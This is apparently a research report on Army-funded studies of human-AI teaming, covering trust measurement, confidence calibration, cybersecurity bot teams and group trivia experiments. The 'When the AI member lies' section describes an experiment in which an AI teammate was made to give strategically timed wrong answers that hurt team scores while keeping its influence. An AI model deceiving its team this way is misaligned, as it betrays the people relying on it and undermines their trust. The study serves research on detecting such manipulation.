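ARO has also funded research on decisions that have no right answer to check against after each trial. Susannah Paletz of the University of Maryland leads a three-year, $616,700 project on AI in intelligence analysis, according to Maryland Today's *Army Research Office Grant to Fund Study to Improve Intelligence Analysis*. The project studies shift changes, when one analyst takes over unfinished work from another. An AI agent such as a chatbot might help by passing on what the first analyst found, but it might also pass on mistakes or leave out something the second analyst needed.

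ARO's announcement, quoted in insideHPC's *Woman-led Team to Research Human-AI Collaboration in Army Intelligence*, says the work is key to letting analysts place "appropriately-calibrated trust in AI technology". The team includes software researchers from Fraunhofer USA and a business professor from Duquesne University. Paletz wanted a task that would reproduce the problems of a handover but be simple enough for people with minimal training. The researchers planned to use it to study when analysts can safely trust an AI and how they can spot errors in its output.

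Omissions make this harder to study than the face-search task. An analyst can check and reject a false statement in a summary. If the chatbot leaves out the one report that mattered, the analyst has nothing to reject, and the omission would not appear in a log of accepted and overridden answers. The experimenters would have to plant important facts in the first shift and see whether those facts appear in the second analyst's conclusions. A simple task makes this possible because the experimenters know every fact in it, but it also removes the background knowledge that might lead an experienced analyst to notice an omission.

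### Measuring trust and reliance

A study's conclusion can depend on whether it measures trust, with a questionnaire, or reliance, with a log of decisions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of a combat identification aid, by contrast, people who did not know how reliable the aid was both trusted it less and relied on it less than people who did.

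A log can mislead as well if it records only how often people accept advice. Take two crews using an aid that gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Crew B | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Both crews accept 80% of the advice, which matches the aid's reliability. Crew A can tell good advice from bad, but Crew B accepts the same share of each. This difference shows only when good and bad advice are counted separately, so an experiment has to include enough bad advice to measure how often crews accept it. If the aid is very accurate, experimenters have to run many trials or deliberately make the aid less accurate.

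### Do explanations help?

Designers often hope to turn a Crew B into a Crew A by having the machine explain its advice. The main objection is that an explanation may persuade people without informing them. Mehrotra and colleagues report that early users of computer decision aids tended to over-trust advice even when it was clearly wrong, a problem known as automation bias. A fluent explanation gives such users another reason to agree. They could then accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice, and researchers who asked them only about trust would conclude that the explanation had worked.

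Defenders of explanations can plausibly reply that only particular explanations have this fault. A good one would give people something to check against what they already know, so that a bad reason exposes a bad answer. But this means that accurate information alone may not be enough, and research on a simpler aid, the confidence score, supports that. Many systems show such a score beside each answer, such as "80% sure". The score is calibrated if answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Designers expected calibrated scores to help people most.

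User studies have not shown that people decide better with calibrated confidence scores than with uncalibrated ones, according to Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. In one study they cite, people tended to do better when the machine's scores were skewed towards too much or too little confidence. In another, scores helped, but calibrated scores helped no more than uncalibrated ones. They cite a theoretical explanation, which is that a person may know things the machine doesn't, so a score that is correct on average over all cases can be wrong for the cases in which this person has doubts. A useful score would have to be correct for each level of the person's own confidence.

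The same gap appears when a program combines the two judgments itself. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that takes the machine's probabilities and adjusts them by how often the person is right for each kind of object. Suppose a machine is 80% sure that a vehicle is a truck, and a soldier who is right 70% of the time says it is a car:

- Truck: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24
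- Car: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

The combined answer is "truck", with a probability of 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. But the 70% is the soldier's average accuracy. If the soldier saw this vehicle clearly and is 95% likely to be right about it, the figures become 0.04 for a truck and 0.19 for a car, and the answer is "car" with a probability of 83%. The method cannot make this adjustment because it receives only the soldier's answer. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the method does not preserve the person's calibration, and they found the same in experiments with real human judgments. The Shanechi-Poli project tries to fill this gap by estimating the soldier's confidence in each decision.

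A system could instead assign each decision to either the person or the machine. It would have to identify the cases where the person is better, and Nalisnick and colleagues show that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. In those cases the soldier would have to decide when to overrule the machine, so the quality of the machine's explanations would still matter.

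The confidence-score studies do not settle the argument about explanations, because people may use a score differently from a reason. They do cast doubt on the assumption that accurate information about a machine is enough to produce good decisions. An experiment on explanations would need to count separately how many of the machine's right answers and wrong answers participants accept, and to give some participants knowledge that the machine lacks.

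## Studies of teams that include AI agents

A soldier who uses a decision aid alone has to weigh its advice against their own judgment. In a group, each member also has to decide how much to listen to the others, and if one persuasive member believes a faulty agent, the rest may follow. ARO has funded research on such groups in network defence, where an enemy tries to fool both the people and the software, and in quiz games, where the researchers know every right answer.

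### Human-bot cybersecurity teams

Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison leads the network-defence project, "Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams". ARO funds it through the MURI program, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to seven academic teams* (2021). The other American members are at Carnegie Mellon University, Pennsylvania State University and the University of California San Diego. One of them, the computer scientist Kamalika Chaudhuri, was to receive $750,000, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Science Professor Will Help Defend Human-Bot Teams Against Adversaries* (2021). Three Australian universities (Melbourne, Macquarie and Newcastle) also joined, but the Australian government pays for their part, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Building better human-bot cybersecurity teams*. Papers from the Australian members may therefore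 not be ARO-funded.

Security analysts face more intrusion logs, network traffic and suspicious files than they can read, and machine-learning bots already filter some of this material for them. The project's proposal, which Tkacik (2021), in *CyLab researchers awarded MURI grant to study human-bot teams*, quotes, argued that "little is known about how to manage, observe, and improve hybrid teams". The researchers set out to answer four questions:

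- How can a bot explain its workings in terms that a security analyst would use?
- How can engineers make a bot that examines malware and network logs harder to fool?
- How do analysts combine information into a decision, and what do they think the bots are doing?
- How can the whole team adapt when an attacker learns its habits?

The Australian Department of Defence (2021) also expected the project to explore how bots could form teams among themselves.

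The goals behind these two questions could conflict. According to the Wisconsin announcement, explanations should lead analysts to trust the bots and do less work by hand. This saves time while a bot is working properly, but once an attacker has learned to fool it, the analysts' trust helps the attacker because nobody is checking the bot's work by hand.

### Predicting a defender's choices from memory

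Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon and a member of the MURI team, builds computer models that imitate human decision-making by basing each choice on the results of similar past choices. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) reports a test of such a model against human players. The paper has no funding statement, so only its subject and Gonzalez's membership in the MURI team connect it to the ARO project.

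The model stores each experience as an "instance" made up of the situation, the action taken and the result. When it next has to choose, it follows four steps.

1. It gives each relevant instance an activation, a number for how easily the memory comes to mind. Activation decays with time and includes some random noise.
2. It turns the activations into probabilities of recalling each instance.
3. For each possible action, it multiplies every remembered result by its probability and adds up the products. The total is the action's blended value.
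4. It picks the action with the highest blended value. If results arrive late, it shares the credit or blame among the earlier actions.

Suppose a defender has twice restored an infected server from a backup. The recent attempt cost 2 points and an older one cost 10. If the probabilities of recalling them are 0.7 and 0.3, the blended value of restoring is

(0.7 × −2) + (0.3 × −10) = −4.4

If deleting the malicious code has a blended value of −5, the model restores the server. Suppose restoring it loses 10 points this time. The new memory is the easiest to recall, so the recall probabilities might become 0.5 for the new loss, 0.3 for the loss of 2 and 0.2 for the oldest loss. The value of restoring falls to −7.6, so the model deletes the code next time, just as a person can change their choice after a single bad result.

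*Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) describes a browser game in which people defended a small computer network against a simulated attacker. In each turn, a player chose a computer and then monitored it, analysed it, removed malicious code from it or restored it. The attacker was either Beeline, which had prior knowledge of the network and went directly to its target, or Meander, which tried to take over every computer in turn. Each of 120 people played seven games of 25 turns against one of the two attackers. Forty simulated defenders each played 2,000 games in every condition.

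People and models both lost more points to Beeline at first, and both improved more against Beeline than against Meander. But people learned much faster, as the model's learning curve covered nearly 300 times as many games as a person played. Du and colleagues compared average losses, which can match even if the model wrongly predicts most individual choices. They left predicting each person's decisions to later work.

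The people and the models also defended the network separately, so the experiment did not test a team. In a future team, a bot that could predict an analyst's next move could take a different task, or warn the analyst when they were about to give a recent bad result more weight than a long good record.

### Groups that can consult AI agents

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, study a team as a network of people who influence one another. *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) reviews the group's own experiments, and its acknowledgement names both ARL and ARO.

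In these experiments, four people answered a series of factual questions on subjects such as history and science. Each person had an AI agent, and the agents differed in accuracy. The members first answered alone, then saw one another's answers and discussed them by text chat. If they were still unsure, the group could consult one of the agents before submitting a final answer. The screen then showed the correct answer, so the group could learn which members and agents to believe.

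Every few questions, each member divided 100 chips among the four people, themselves included, to show how much each had shaped their own final answers. The chips a person kept stood for the part that the discussion had not affected. Members rated the agents' accuracy separately. Sociologists have long measured influence this way, and they use the results to predict how opinions change. If *s* is the share of chips that a person keeps, the standard formula is

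new opinion = (1 − *s*) × (weighted average of everyone's current opinions) + *s* × (own starting opinion)

Suppose someone who is 90% sure of an answer keeps 40 chips and gives 30, 20 and 10 to three others, who are 50%, 50% and 20% sure of it. The weighted average is 0.63, so the person's new opinion is 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 74%, a drop of 16 percentage points after one round of discussion.

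The chips record what people believe influenced them, and those beliefs may be wrong. By this measure, members who answered more questions correctly gained more influence, but so did members who were merely more confident. The least accurate members were also the worst at recognising the experts.

The groups did worse with the AI agents. Members came to judge one another accurately but had difficulty judging the agents. They were cautious and tried the agents too rarely to learn what each could do. When a group did consult an agent, it relied too heavily on the answer, and members struggled to weigh a wrong answer from the agent against a right one from a teammate. The two problems may be related, since a group that rarely consults an agent has little evidence for doubting it.

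Askarisichani and colleagues also compared four models of what a group would do. Two of them combined estimates of how accurate or influential each member was. The other two added prospect theory, a psychological account of risk in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and predicted the groups' choices better. A group's decision to consult an agent therefore depended on both how its members felt about risk and how accurate they thought the agent was.

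### When the AI member lies

A later Santa Barbara experiment made the AI a permanent member of the group and then had it work against the other members. The paper, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges ARO funding. Seventy-five university students played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three. In each round the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, talked it over and divided influence points among themselves and the AI. Only points given to a member with the right answer counted towards the team's score.

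In a hypothetical round, two of the three students are right. Each student has one point to divide and gives 0.4 to the AI and 0.2 to each of the three students.

| The AI's answer | Points on students who are right | Points on the AI that count | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Wrong | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| No AI, points shared equally | 2.0 | None | 2.0 |

A right answer from the AI raises the team's score by 0.4, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.8. At this level of influence, an AI that is right 75% of the time helps the team, which averages 2.1. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50% and the students do not adjust, the average falls to 1.8 and they would do better without it.

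The AI was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. In the last 15, without the students' knowledge, a program chose when the AI would give a wrong answer. The program predicted how the students would divide their points and looked for choices that would hurt the score while preserving the AI's influence. The experiment tested how people respond to a record of right and wrong answers, not how a real AI system fails, because the AI was not a chatbot trying to answer trivia questions.

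Twelve teams faced a version of the program that relied on a psychological theory of trust. The theory represents trust as a probability distribution with an average of

(1 + *a* × successes) ÷ (2 + *a* × successes + *b* × failures)

where *a* and *b* are the person's sensitivities to success and failure. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, someone with both sensitivities at 1 has an average trust of 75%. Three more wrong answers lower it only to 60%. Someone for whom failures count three times as much starts at 56% and drops to 36%. The other 13 teams faced a version that used a small neural network trained on how earlier players had divided their points.

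The neural-network version clearly lowered scores, but the drop under the theory-based version could have been chance (p = 0.12). The theory predicted the division of points less accurately than a rule that gave everyone equal influence, which is a reason not to treat trust as a running count of successes and failures.

The students learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done significant harm. Musaffar and colleagues found that the teams did not learn to give more weight to their best player or less to their worst. This is almost the reverse of the earlier result, in which groups judged people well and agents badly. One likely reason is that the students saw an answer from the AI in every round, while the earlier groups saw one only when they asked. Musaffar and colleagues also suggest the students may have been too similar in skill to tell apart.

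No team played the last 15 rounds with an honest AI, so tiredness could explain some of the fall in scores. Tiredness would not easily explain why the neural-network version did significantly more harm than the other version. The game also revealed the right answer after every round, which seldom happens in real work. Without that feedback, people would be slower to notice a bad agent, but an attacker would also know less about how much they still trusted it.

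Musaffar and colleagues then tested whether a language model could protect a team by dividing the points itself. They gave four models the record of who had been right, the players' answers and the chat logs. The attack lowered the scores of all four, including DeepSeek-R1, which did slightly better than the students overall. These models date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than current ones. The researchers tested one model with and without the chat logs, and it did better with them, so the students' conversations held clues to who was right that their track records did not.

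ARO has continued to fund this research. In September 2025 it made an agreement with Beau Schelble, an industrial engineer at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to study attacks that undermine human-AI teams. Schelble has since written a theoretical paper with Gonzalez and others on human-AI teams, but it contains no new data and does not test any attack.

### Is a machine a teammate?

All this research uses the language of teams, but there is a serious case against applying it to machines. Members of an infantry squad share the danger, and the Army can punish one who abandons the others. A program loses nothing if the mission fails and cannot be held responsible for a death it helped to cause. Calling it a teammate may obscure who is responsible and lead people to interpret its behaviour as they would a colleague's. People can reasonably infer something about a colleague's character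 from ten honest rounds, but the trivia AI's first ten rounds gave the students no basis for predicting what it would do in the eleventh.

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, including Schelble, defend the term "team" in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) but concede much of this criticism. They accept that AI cannot hold moral responsibility and want people to approve every consequential decision. By "team" they mean people and AI agents who depend on one another to reach a shared goal, and they deny that the word implies a humanlike machine.

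Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) are more positive in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. A pilot treats an autopilot as part of the controls because its behaviour is rigid and easy to check. The same pilot would hesitate to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman, and would want to know whether the drone understood the threat in the same way and would help when needed. The design of an ordinary tool does not address these questions about a partner's intentions. Lyons and colleagues expect that lessons from research on human teams, which stresses shared goals, shared understanding and communication, will probably apply to teams with such machines too.

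This argument works for the design of machines but is weaker as advice on what to tell soldiers, who will hear "teammate" with its everyday meaning. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) bears on that risk. Teams shut out an unhelpful AI and remained close-knit when it seemed robotic, but when an equally unhelpful AI seemed human, they failed to shut it out and their cohesion suffered. Calling a machine a tool would not stop it from influencing a group, though, because the AI also affected people who did not trust it or see it as a member. Teams that resisted an unhelpful AI on the central parts of a task could still pick up its language on minor ones, even in a second study where the AI only followed a script.

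Some experiments vary only what people believe about their teammates. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of the field, describes one that compared all-human teams with teams whose members believed they were working with autonomous agents. This design can isolate the effect of that belief, but it cannot show whether a real agent would improve the team.

Gonzalez and colleagues set a demanding standard for human-AI teams, called complementarity, which requires people and AI together to do better than either could alone. They describe the evidence as mixed. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), mixed teams outscored all-human ones, but teams made up only of AI agents scored highest, so agents did worse with people on their teams. Members of the mixed teams also rated their team's shared thinking 58% lower than members of all-human teams did. The agents were useful for raising human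 teams' scores, but the result gives little support to the idea that people and agents were thinking together.

*AI, Take the Wheel*, a newer study, had more favourable results. In it, 23 expert quiz players worked with 16 AI agents over 24 matches and chose when to hand a question to an agent or accept its suggestion. Together they did better than either the people or the agents alone. The players missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from a correct suggestion and followed a misleading one in 1.7% of cases, so they showed little of the heavy over-reliance seen at Santa Barbara. There is no sign that ARO funded either this study or *Who/What is My Teammate?*.

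Quiz experts know their own strengths unusually well, and they were not outnumbered by machines in combat. Gonzalez and colleagues report that people who are in the minority on human-AI teams can trust less and share less knowledge. Soldiers would be in the minority in the platoons that Lane and Rexwinkle described, which have more systems than people.
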